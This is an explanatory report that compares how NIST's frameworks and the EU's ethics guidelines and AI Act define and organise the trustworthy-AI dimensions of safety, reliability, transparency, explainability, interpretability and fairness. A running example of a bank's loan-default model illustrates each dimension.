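# Lists of technical risk dimensions for trustworthy AI: safety, transparency, reliability, interpretability, fairness and explainability

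## What the six dimensions mean and what the lists are for

"Trustworthy AI" is the usual term in policy and technical standards for AI systems that people have good reason to rely on. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have drawn up lists of the qualities that affect whether a system is trustworthy. These qualities are called principles, requirements, characteristics or attributes, among other names, but this report calls them all dimensions. Six dimensions recur across the lists: safety, transparency, reliability, interpretability, fairness and explainability. Many lists also include privacy, security and accountability.

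The field has never agreed on a vocabulary. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collect such lists in a public database. By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents, all but five of which were published after 2020. They found that authors use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. They give the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

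### Six dimensions of a loan model

An invented example helps to explain the terms. A bank uses a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default within two years, based on the applicant's income, debts, job history and past repayments. The bank lends if the probability is below 10 per cent and refuses if it is above. It built the model from the records of earlier borrowers.

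| Dimension | Working definition | A failure of the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under stated conditions | The bank lends to people who cannot carry the debt, and some of them lose their homes |
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | For a week the model treats monthly incomes as yearly ones, and the bank refuses good applicants |
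| Transparency | Information about the system and its outputs is available to those who need it | Applicants never learn that a model scored them |
| Explainability | The system, or a tool applied to it, can give an account of how an output came about | An applicant asks why the bank refused, and the bank can produce only the score |
| Interpretability | A person can understand the model or its output | The model combines several hundred inputs in ways that nobody at the bank can follow |
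| Fairness | The system does not treat people or groups unjustifiably differently | A man gets the loan and a woman with identical finances does not |

The wording for safety and reliability follows ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international technical specification. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also quotes this specification.

The fairness example comes from Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory. They call it disparate treatment, which occurs when two people differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender and the model gives them different predictions. They also describe disparate impact, in which the predictions count against members of one group more often than members of another. A bank that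 deletes gender from its application form can still produce disparate impact, for instance if the model marks down part-time workers and more women than men work part-time. Applying the word "unjustifiably" in the definition takes judgement. Few people would object to a bank that refuses heavily indebted applicants more often than others, but no calculation can determine which differences are justified.

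### Pairs that are easy to confuse

Accuracy is the closeness of a system's results to the true values. Reliability adds a requirement and a period of time. Suppose the bank needs at least 80 per cent of its lending decisions to turn out right in every month of the year. One model gets 85 per cent right each month. Another gets 95 per cent right in ten months and 65 per cent in the other two, for an average of 90. The model with the 90 per cent average is the more accurate over the year, and it is the less reliable, because it misses the bank's requirement twice. (In practice the bank would struggle to work out either figure, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

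The requirement has to be explicit because a single wrong answer from a statistical model is not a failure. Levene and colleagues point out that one wrong result from a program that sorts numbers reveals a bug, whereas engineers judge a machine-learning model by its proportion of correct decisions. A bank that has not stated the proportion it needs cannot tell whether its model is reliable.

Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance when conditions or inputs change. Levene and colleagues tie reliability to normal circumstances and robustness to a wide range of them, including ones that nobody anticipated. If the bank's records all come from years of steady growth, the model may score applicants reliably while growth lasts and then make serious errors in a recession. Engineers made much the same distinction before machine learning was common. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and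 colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined robustness as dependability despite faults from outside the system. The terms are still used inconsistently. NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a discussion draft, applies "reliable" to a model whose output barely moves when its input changes slightly, which many engineers would call robustness. A claim that a system is reliable therefore means little unless its author states the conditions.

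*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety measures stop a system from harming its environment, while security measures stop the environment, often an adversary in it, from harming the system. It is a safety failure if the loan model steers borrowers into financial ruin. An outsider tampering with the repayment records from which the bank builds the model is a security failure, which may well lead to a safety failure later.

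Khlaaf also objects to treating an AI system as safe when it does what its makers intended. In safety engineering, a requirement states what a system should do, while safety concerns the damage that may follow even when the system meets that requirement. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is required to take up the right lane for a coming turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, speed up or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Khlaaf concludes that "value alignment", the project of building AI systems whose goals match human values, is a kind of requirement and cannot replace a safety assessment.

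An alignment researcher could reply that a system with the right values would care about other road users too. Khlaaf argues that complex systems produce unforeseen harm even when their specifications are well meant, so somebody has to look for the harm separately. The loan model supports Khlaaf's view. The bank may have asked for as much interest income as possible, and a model that finds borrowers who will pay a lot before their finances collapse does what the bank asked. Lender and borrower want different things, so a model that behaves as the lender intended can still be unsafe for the borrower.

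Transparency concerns what information is available about a system, while explainability concerns whether there is an account of a particular output. The bank could publish the model's code, all its numerical weights and a description of the training data, and a refused applicant would still not know why they were refused. As NIST pointed out in the 2021 draft, even complete information doesn't give an explanation to a reader who lacks the technical background. Conversely, a letter that reads "your debts are too high for your income" explains a refusal without disclosing that a model was involved, where its data came from or who decided to use it.

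A model can be explainable without being simple, because the explanation can come from a separate tool. Levene and colleagues describe a well-known one, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). In outline, LIME would take one person's application to the loan model, make many copies with small changes, such as slightly more income or slightly less debt, and record the model's score for each. It would then fit a simple weighted sum that gives nearly the same scores. The weights show which facts mattered, but only for applications close to this one, so a different applicant needs a new sum. Whether the result counts as a good explanation depends partly on who receives it, since an account of a diagnosis that satisfies a doctor may mean nothing to the patient.

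Interpretability concerns what a person can understand, but official sources contradict each other on what the word means. NIST wrote in 2023 that explainability answers "how" a system reached a decision and interpretability answers "why". Levene and colleagues say the reverse. They also say there is no consensus yet on how to measure either quality. Anyone comparing two documents on interpretability has to check first whether each one is about the inner workings of a model or the meaning of its output.

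### From dimension to harm

A dimension is only a heading, so people have to connect it to events before they can act on it. A threat is a specific way a system could fail, by accident or attack. A failure occurs when the system stops doing what it should. Harm is the damage that follows; *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) defines it as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests".

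In the table's example for the reliability dimension, the threat is that the company supplying income data might switch from yearly to monthly figures without telling the bank. The failure occurs when it does and the model scores everyone on a twelfth of their income. The harm is that a family loses a house, and perhaps a deposit, because the loan did not come through. Each has its own remedy. Checking incoming figures addresses the threat, an alarm on the daily refusal rate catches the failure, and an appeals desk that can quickly reverse a decision limits the harm.

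Avižienis and colleagues distinguish more steps before the failure. The missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness inside the system that may lie dormant for years. The supplier's change is an external fault. Together they produce an error, a wrong value in the system, which here is the income figure. A failure occurs only if the error reaches the service that users receive, and many errors never do. For example, an applicant with no debts may get the loan even if the system records only a twelfth of her income. Harm can also occur without a failure, so a search for malfunctions alone would miss cases like the bank whose system maximized interest as the bank had asked.

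Other fields divide the chain differently. Avižienis and colleagues apply "threat" to faults, errors and failures alike. Khlaaf uses "threat" only for security and "hazard" for a condition that can result in harm. A hazard becomes a risk once someone judges how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is a language model whose text encodes bias against some groups, and it is rated "critical" in severity with a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten.

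Standards also differ on what "risk" means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is about harm to people, with the general management standard ISO 31000, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and can include opportunities. A bank that follows ISO 31000 could record unpaid loans as its main risk and not record the risk that borrowers lose their homes.

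For the last link, governments have begun to agree on terms for reporting. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident in *Name it to tame it* as an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property, communities or the environment, and breaches of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the bank's refusals amounted to unlawful discrimination, they would be an incident even if every refused applicant found a loan elsewhere.

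### Four kinds of list

Lists of AI risks and goals can look alike but serve different purposes. Some set out ethical principles for people to follow, such as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its principle on transparency and explainability calls on those who develop and run AI systems to provide "meaningful information", so that people know when they are dealing with one and can challenge its output. If a bank uses an AI system, this duty falls on the bank, which could meet much of it with a well-written notice and no change to the model.

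Lists of properties describe the system. Avižienis and colleagues list availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability as the attributes of a dependable computer system, and add confidentiality for a secure one. In principle, an engineer can test a system for such a property, given a requirement and stated conditions.

Some lists sort risks by their source. Slattery and colleagues classify each risk in their database by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. A programmer's failure to check the units of the income data would count as human, unintentional and pre-deployment. Only 13 per cent of the risks in the database arise before deployment, while 62 per cent arise after it.

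Lists of types of harm start from the people affected. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) summarises two that researchers often use. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind sort harms into six groups, which range from toxic content and misinformation to socioeconomic and environmental harms. Renee Shelby and colleagues use five groups. One is allocative harm, where somebody misses out on money or an opportunity, such as a loan wrongly refused. Such lists help people decide whom to ask and what to compensate, but they don't show which part of the model to fix.

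The same word can appear in different kinds of list. The OECD's principles treat transparency as a duty, NIST's 2023 framework treats it as a characteristic of systems, and NIST's 2021 draft treats it as an area where risk arises. Slattery and colleagues classify "lack of transparency or interpretability" as a hazard or harm, alongside cyberattacks and environmental damage. Two organisations can therefore both report that they have "addressed transparency" when one has published a policy and the other has rebuilt a model.

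### Where the lists came from

The current lists draw on two traditions. The engineering tradition is older, and the work behind the 2004 paper by Avižienis and colleagues began in 1980 with a joint committee on terminology. The paper's attributes include reliability and safety, but not fairness, transparency, explainability or interpretability. The second tradition, statements of ethical and political principle, made fairness and transparency prominent in official lists. Three of these statements became common reference points.

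An expert group convened by the European Commission presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, after a consultation on a first draft drew more than 500 comments. The guidelines contain seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety", "transparency" and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". On 22 May 2019, the OECD adopted its Recommendation, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than 50 experts had helped to scope its five principles. The Recommendation carries political weight but is not legally binding. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023 and the principles in 2024, when it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

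The United States followed with *Executive Order 13960*, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020. It gives federal agencies nine principles for their own use of AI. Among other things, that use must be "accurate, reliable, and effective", "safe, secure, and resilient", "understandable" and "transparent". The order does not cover defence and national security systems, AI inside common commercial products, or research.

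None of the three documents has a principle named interpretability, and the OECD document has none named reliability. Later authors formed the set of six by merging and splitting the documents' principles. The 2021 NIST draft, for example, names all three documents as its starting points.

Three questions apply to any such list, and to any system that people judge by one: how the list defines its dimensions, what it helps people find, and how the dimensions affect one another. Two national laboratories swap "how" and "why" in their definitions, so a shared word is weak evidence of a shared meaning. The frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed cover on average 8 of the 24 areas of risk in their classification, and a team that works down a list may never look at the areas the list omits. Avižienis and colleagues warned in 2004 that even among engineering attributes, availability can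 conflict with safety and with confidentiality.

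## The US list: NIST's three tiers of 2021 and seven characteristics of 2023

NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, wrote two general lists of dimensions. The first appeared in October 2021, in a draft taxonomy of AI risk that responded to public comments on eight characteristics of trustworthy AI NIST had proposed. The second appeared in January 2023, in the finished AI Risk Management Framework. By then, NIST had abandoned the idea that some dimensions are purely technical.

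### Three tiers and a test for "technical"

The 2021 draft sorts the sources of AI risk into three tiers. The technical tier contains accuracy, reliability, robustness, and security together with resilience. The socio-technical tier covers how people perceive a system and contains explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and absence of bias. The third tier, guiding principles, contains fairness, accountability and transparency. NIST thought nobody could measure these values consistently across fields because their meaning depends on context.

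An attribute counts as technical if an automated process can measure the risk without much human input. If a person has to make the judgement or interpret the output, the attribute falls in another category. The distinction was meant to identify attributes that engineers can write into a requirements document with a threshold, measure the same way in banking and in medicine, and manage like the risks in any other engineering project.

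The bank in the earlier example refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 10 per cent. A program can raise every applicant's income by 1 per cent and record how far the scores move, but it can't find out whether refused applicants understood their letters, because that requires the applicants themselves. NIST noted that psychologists' questionnaires can readily measure how widely people's interpretations differ. Interpretability is therefore measurable, and it fails the test only because measuring it requires people.

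Of the six dimensions, NIST classed only reliability as technical. The exclusion of safety may surprise engineers, who calculate failure rates for aircraft and power stations, but NIST was thinking of medicine, where a drug is either "safe and efficacious" or not. The US Food and Drug Administration convenes panels of experts to set the standard for new medical devices, a process that NIST described as "not without social influence". A bank could likewise count the borrowers who lose their homes, but someone would still have to decide what number is acceptable.

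Reliability also requires human judgment. A program can calculate that 83 per cent of the bank's decisions turned out right, but a person chose 80 per cent as the requirement. NIST acknowledged in the draft that people must decide which metrics to use and what values to demand. Similarly, a program can quickly compare refusal rates for men and women, but deciding whether the gap is justified is harder. The draft partly allows for this by listing absence of bias as a socio-technical attribute and fairness as a principle, with absence of bias arguably necessary for fairness. The test therefore separates measuring from judging, but every dimension on the list involves both.

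NIST also had difficulty applying its own test. It classed security as technical while admitting that researchers were still developing specific measures for it. Transparency appears in two tiers. In the draft's overview, it is a matter of perception, concerning whether a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance. In the detailed definitions, it is a guiding principle, meaning the extent to which information is available to someone making a judgement about the system. Privacy moves the other way, from a value in the overview to a socio-technical attribute in the definitions.

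These could be drafting slips, but transparency does fit in more than one tier. The bank can count the documents it has published, ask applicants whether the documents helped, or debate how much it owes applicants. Counting belongs to the technical tier because a program could do it, asking applicants belongs to the socio-technical tier, and the debate belongs to the tier of principles.

### Seven characteristics and no tiers

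The 2023 framework is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size in any sector. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview. One half explains what makes an AI system trustworthy, and the other describes four kinds of work that NIST calls govern (setting up responsibilities), map (understanding the context), measure (testing the system) and manage (acting on the results).

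In 2023 NIST listed seven characteristics: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness with harmful bias managed. It called all seven socio-technical. In 2021 NIST had introduced the second tier with a point about choosing metrics and thresholds, and it now applied that point to every characteristic.

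| Dimension | Place in the 2021 draft | Place in the 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Technical attribute | Paired with validity, as the base for the rest |
| Safety | Socio-technical attribute | A characteristic of its own |
| Explainability | Socio-technical attribute | Paired with interpretability |
| Interpretability | Socio-technical attribute | Paired with explainability |
| Transparency | Perception in the overview, guiding principle in the definitions | Paired with accountability, set across all the others |
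| Fairness | Guiding principle, with bias listed separately | Joined with the management of harmful bias |

"Valid and reliable" is one of two characteristics with a special position in NIST's diagram. It forms the base, because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A loan model that predicts default no better than chance would therefore not be trustworthy, even if it were transparent and fair.

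"Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them. NIST pointed out that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is accurate or fair. An outside auditor can't check the bank's refusal rates until the bank releases them. Transparency had a weaker role in 2021, when NIST described it as often a means to a broader value such as accountability.

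The 2023 text also describes fairness in more detail, distinguishing three kinds of bias that can occur without intent to discriminate. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society. The bank's records might reflect decades in which it hardly lent in certain districts. Computational and statistical bias comes from errors such as unrepresentative samples, for instance if the records contain few self-employed people. Human-cognitive bias concerns how people use a system's output. A loan officer might trust a score because it is given to two decimal places. Removing bias may not be enough to make a system fair. Even if a model's predictions are balanced across groups, a blind applicant may be unable to use the online application form.

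NIST wrote that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but also that all seven characteristics rarely apply in every setting. A team therefore has to decide which ones apply before it can look for the weakest. If the bank's model scores badly on explainability, the bank can make the model appear more trustworthy by deciding that explainability matters little for small loans. The list doesn't prevent this, although a bank that followed its advice on transparency would at least have to disclose the decision.

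### Two meanings of "reliable"

NIST used the term "reliability" in both documents, but with different meanings. In 2021 it meant stability under small changes of input and freedom from measurement bias. NIST borrowed this idea from the social sciences, where researchers ask whether a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure and how much noise it picks up. The measures NIST suggested included Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for how far several raters agree beyond chance. In 2023 NIST adopted the engineering definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, which is performance without failure over a stated period.

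A model can meet either definition and fail the other. Suppose the loan model's scores drop sharply at a monthly income of $2,000, so that an applicant on $1,999 gets a default probability of 14 per cent and an otherwise identical applicant on $2,000 gets 6 per cent. The model is unreliable under the 2021 definition. But if few applicants have incomes near $2,000, the bank may still get 85 per cent of its decisions right every month, above the 80 per cent it requires, and the model is reliable under the 2023 definition. Now suppose instead that the scores change smoothly with income, but the server crashes and the bank gets no scores for three days. That is a failure under the 2023 definition but not under the 2021 definition, which doesn't cover outages.

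The bank mostly needs the 2023 property, while the applicant who is one dollar short would care more about the 2021 one. The framework covers the 2021 property only indirectly, as part of robustness, and doesn't specifically mention small changes.

The new definition also changed how reliability is tested. Under the old definition, engineers could test for insensitivity to small changes in an afternoon, before the bank lends any money. Performance over time takes longer to observe, and NIST accordingly wrote that organisations often assess reliability by continued testing or monitoring. The loan model predicts default within two years, so the bank has to wait up to two years to learn whether an approval was right. Until then it can watch for crashes and strange inputs, but it can't be sure that the predictions are accurate.

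NIST also changed its definition of robustness. In 2021 a model was robust if it applied in settings beyond those in which its developers trained it. The 2023 version adds that a system in an unexpected setting should behave in ways that minimise harm to people. A loan model could satisfy this by referring an applicant unlike any in its training data to a human instead of issuing an unreliable prediction. This requirement overlaps considerably with safety, and it makes robustness harder to reduce to an error rate on new data, the measure NIST suggested in 2021.

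### What, how and why in one refusal

According to NIST, transparency can show "what happened" in a system, explainability can show "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can show "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST also defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of its intended function.

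Suppose the bank refuses a woman's application. The answer to "what happened" is that a statistical model used her income, debts, job history and past repayments to estimate her probability of default at 14 per cent, the bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent, and no employee reviewed the case.

The bank could answer "how" by breaking the score down. The average applicant's probability is 6 per cent. This applicant's debts added 7 points, her short time in her current job added 3, and her clean repayment record took off 2, which makes 14 per cent.

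To answer "why", the bank has to connect the number with its purpose. It could tell her that it expects about 14 in every 100 applicants like her to default within two years, that it does not lend at that level of risk, and that her debts are the main reason. It could add that the score is not a judgement of her honesty. She would then know what the decision means and have some idea of what to change.

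The scheme works well as a checklist for a refusal letter. A letter with only the first answer doesn't explain her own case, and one with only the breakdown gives her figures without explaining what they mean. The scheme works less well for classifying statements. "Your debts are the main reason" belongs under "why", yet the bank got it from the breakdown under "how". Most people who ask why a bank refused them would accept either. This may be partly why Levene and colleagues could assign "how" and "why" the other way round without obvious error.

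She might also ask why the limit is 10 per cent, or why a short time in a job should count against her when her last employer went bankrupt. She would be asking for a justification, which an explanation of how the model works cannot provide. The closest NIST characteristic is "accountable and transparent", which includes how people made design and deployment decisions and who made them. She could use that information to find out who set the limit and when, but it would not give her a reason to accept the limit.

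The scheme also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. The breakdown above might come from a separate tool that approximates the model badly in her case, and the letter would read just as well. Machine-learning researchers, who mostly use "interpretability" to mean an understanding of the model's inner workings, directly test whether an explanation matches the model.

### Trade-offs that analysis can reveal but not resolve

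In 2023 NIST acknowledged that interpretability can conflict with privacy and with predictive accuracy. It also said that techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which then affects decisions about fairness. If the bank adds random noise to its records so that nobody can identify a borrower, the noise will preserve the pattern among 50,000 salaried borrowers but may hide the pattern among 200 recent immigrants, in which case the model will predict worse for them. The 2021 draft contains a more direct conflict between fairness and privacy. To check whether it refuses women more often than men, the bank has to know which applicants are women, and some applicants would consider that information private.

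NIST wrote that analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to handle it. That choice depends on the values at stake, and whoever makes it should do so in a way that is transparent and "appropriately justifiable".

Suppose the bank can choose between a points table with twelve inputs, which gets 82 per cent of decisions right, and a model with several hundred inputs, which gets 86 per cent right. On 10,000 applications a year, the table would make 400 more wrong decisions, but staff could follow every decision and applicants could check it. A statistician can calculate the number of extra errors but not whether it is too many to accept for that benefit.

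I think NIST is right to stop there. A fixed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that suited small loans would be badly wrong for cancer screening, and the framework is meant for both. It would also present a value judgement as a measurement, a confusion that the 2021 tiers made easy.

The framework says less about who should decide. It calls the responsible use of AI a joint responsibility of everyone involved and recommends input from a broad set of interested parties, but it leaves the level of acceptable risk to the organisation. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is guidance from the University of California, Berkeley that builds on the framework. It quotes the item under which the organisation determines and documents its own risk tolerance. It also quotes the closest thing to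 a fixed limit, a recommendation to stop developing or deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks, for example when severe harm is already occurring. So the bank decides how many wrong refusals are tolerable, although much of the harm falls on the applicants.

A regulator could fill this gap for its own sector. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, tells examiners in a supervisory framework (OCC, 2026) that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, so a conventional scoring model would fall under separate rules on model risk. The bank still keeps much of the choice, since the regulator does not require it to define a separate appetite for AI risk.

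### A list of risks for generative AI

In July 2024 NIST changed the form of its list. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the generative AI profile, applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content, and starts from twelve risks that such models create or make worse.

NIST suggested sorting them into three groups. The first covers risks from model malfunctions: confabulation (confident false statements, often called hallucination), dangerous or violent recommendations, harmful bias or homogenised output, and badly vetted components from outside suppliers. The second covers risks from misuse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, abusive imagery, cyberattacks, large-scale disinformation, and unhealthy arrangements between people and AI systems, such as over-reliance. The third covers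 risks to society as a whole, namely damage to the environment and to intellectual property. Data privacy is in all three groups, so it is a single heading for several different problems, as transparency was in 2021.

A list of risks directs attention to events. A model that produces sexual images of a real person on request could do so accurately and consistently, with full documentation and a clear account of its workings, and a team that checked those qualities might find nothing wrong. The 2024 list explicitly includes this problem. If the bank adds a chatbot, "confabulation" prompts a concrete test of whether the chatbot ever promises applicants a right of appeal that doesn't exist. "Valid and reliable" covers the same fault but is less likely to bring it to mind.

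The drawback is that some dimensions get less attention. None of the twelve risks is a lack of explainability, and transparency appears mainly in connection with suppliers. NIST dealt with this by linking each risk to the characteristics of 2023. For example, it linked weapons information to "safe" and "explainable and interpretable". The link to safety is obvious, but the link to explainability is hard to follow and gives a developer little idea of what to do.

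The profile also raises a difficulty about fairness that the 2023 framework did not address. Harm is judged against a baseline, and NIST acknowledged that the right baseline is hard to establish when the alleged harm is a gap between groups. Suppose human loan officers used to refuse women twice as often as equally qualified men, and the model refuses them one and a half times as often. Women are better off than they were with the loan officers, but the bank is still wronging them if the baseline is equal treatment. NIST avoided the problem by choosing examples in which the AI system leaves someone worse off than they would have been without any AI, which makes the harm clear but leaves out cases like this one.

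NIST limited the profile to risks that already had empirical evidence and excluded "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. Any such list ages quickly, so parts of the profile are already out of date. NIST stated that language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine provides, but this rests on studies of models from 2024 or earlier and is no guide to current ones. By contrast, Barrett and colleagues, writing for developers of the largest models, kept NIST's characteristics and added a separate list of factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic, including a model's ability to manipulate people and the loss of human control over a system.

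### The revision ordered in 2025

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the instruction in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The stated reasons are that government policy should not interfere with free expression and that AI the government buys should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". The passage gives no reason specific to climate change.

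The case for the change is easiest to make for misinformation. When a federal agency lists misinformation as a risk for developers to manage, it gives them a reason to suppress lawful speech that officials consider false, and companies that want government contracts may treat voluntary guidance as an instruction. But models can generate falsehoods at scale whether or not the framework mentions them. Six months before the plan, Barrett and colleagues gave large-scale manipulation through AI-generated misinformation as their leading example of an event with profound consequences. An organisation that takes its checklist from an edited framework would be less likely to look for such manipulation.

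How much the order changes depends on how NIST interprets it. The order does not mention fairness or bias, and the chapter on the seven characteristics does not mention misinformation or climate change. A narrow edit would mainly affect other parts of the framework, such as a section quoted by Barrett and colleagues on prioritising workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when managing AI risks. All seven characteristics could remain. A broad edit could reach the definition of fairness, which includes "concerns for equality and equity". That would matter much more, because the framework would still call for fair systems but give less guidance on what fairness involves.

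The same plan promotes several of the other dimensions. It calls for research on interpretability, control and robustness, on the grounds that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It also describes evaluations as a way to define and measure reliability.

NIST had not published a revised framework by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains current. In a March briefing to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks under the plan. During the summer, the online edition carried a notice that a revised version was in progress, but the summary below it still referred to "inequitable outcomes" and to risks to the planet.

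Its vocabulary is also changing because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST is updating its communications accordingly, although agencies apply the term unevenly (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In the bank regulator's document, the new term covers the technologies that the law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise" and "potential". In recent US documents, therefore, "super intelligence" does not necessarily mean a system more capable than any human. On 9 November, for instance, NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Report" that classifies attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, by the kind of machine learning, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. This list is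 much more detailed than the framework's but covers only one dimension.

### A profile for power stations and water systems

While the revision was under way, NIST began to adapt the existing characteristics to critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced a profile for this purpose in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a two-page concept note dated 7 April. The profile, which NIST has not yet published, will use the characteristics as the framework defines them.

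The note emphasises four needs of infrastructure operators: deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. A system that degrades gracefully loses performance gradually under stress, and a fail-safe system enters a harmless state when it breaks. Its examples include diagnostic assistants that give traceable reasons for their recommendations and robots with backup safety systems.

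These requirements are more specific than "reliable" or "safe", and an engineer could test for them, but none is sufficient alone. A deterministic controller can make the same mistake every time, and it can respond very differently to a slightly different input, the problem that the 2021 definition of reliability addressed. The profile's planned work includes reconciling definitions between AI and the engineering fields that run infrastructure, and Sheh and Stanley ask operators to report sources of "confusion, contradiction, and ambiguity".

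The concept note does not mention fairness or bias. The omission fits NIST's view that some characteristics matter less in some settings, and fairness is not a concern for a system that monitors a turbine for cracks. But the note also covers AI systems that optimise operations and cut back in adverse conditions. Such a system, managing a power grid during a shortage, may have to choose which districts lose electricity. If it minimises cost, it could cut off the same poor district every time, deterministically, with a clear explanation and without any technical failure.

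## The European list: from ethics guidelines to law and standards

NIST's framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The European Union also began with voluntary guidance, the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, but then made much of it law. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets binding requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and European standards bodies are writing technical standards that specify how to meet them. The six dimensions changed in the process. For example, reliability no longer appears under that name, and fairness is covered largely by a provision about data.

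### Seven requirements for every AI system

Five of the six dimensions fall under three of the 2019 requirements: technical robustness and safety, transparency, and fairness, which the guidelines group with diversity and non-discrimination. The other four requirements concern people's control over AI systems, privacy and the handling of data, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. The expert group meant all seven for every AI system, though it accepted that a song recommender raises fewer concerns than a system that proposes medical treatment.

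Each requirement covers several narrower qualities. Technical robustness and safety includes security, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. The group called a system reliable if it works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations, which is closer to a definition of robustness. Transparency includes traceability, explainability and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Fairness includes avoiding unfair bias, making systems accessible to disabled people and consulting those a system affects.

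The group also acknowledged that making a model more explainable can make it less accurate. For cases where nobody can explain a model's output, it suggested other safeguards, such as records that let an auditor trace what happened. The guidelines were not legally binding.

### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The Act treats AI as a matter of product safety, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management. Under this approach, the law sets essential requirements, technical standards supply the detail, and the maker must establish that a product complies before selling it. The main requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, describes these in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* as systems that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.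 Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring of individuals, so the bank's loan model is high-risk. Song recommenders are not on the list, and for them the 2019 requirements remain largely voluntary.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. The bank built the model it uses, so it is both provider and deployer.

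Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life. The risk that remains after all precautions must be "judged to be acceptable", which leaves open who makes that judgment. Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under Articles 11 and 12, the provider must prepare technical documentation and build the system to keep automatic logs. Article 13 requires information for deployers, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, override it and stop it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

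### Where the six dimensions went

| Dimension | Place in the 2019 guidelines | Main place in the AI Act | Planned standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Article 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Reliability | Technical robustness and safety | Article 15, under other names | prEN 18229, Parts 4 and 5 |
| Transparency | A requirement of its own | Articles 11 to 13 | prEN 18229, Parts 1 and 2 |
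| Explainability | Part of transparency | Articles 13 and 86 | Part 2 for Article 13, none for Article 86 |
| Interpretability | No separate place | Articles 13 and 14 | prEN 18229, Parts 2 and 3 |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Articles 9 and 10 | prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 |

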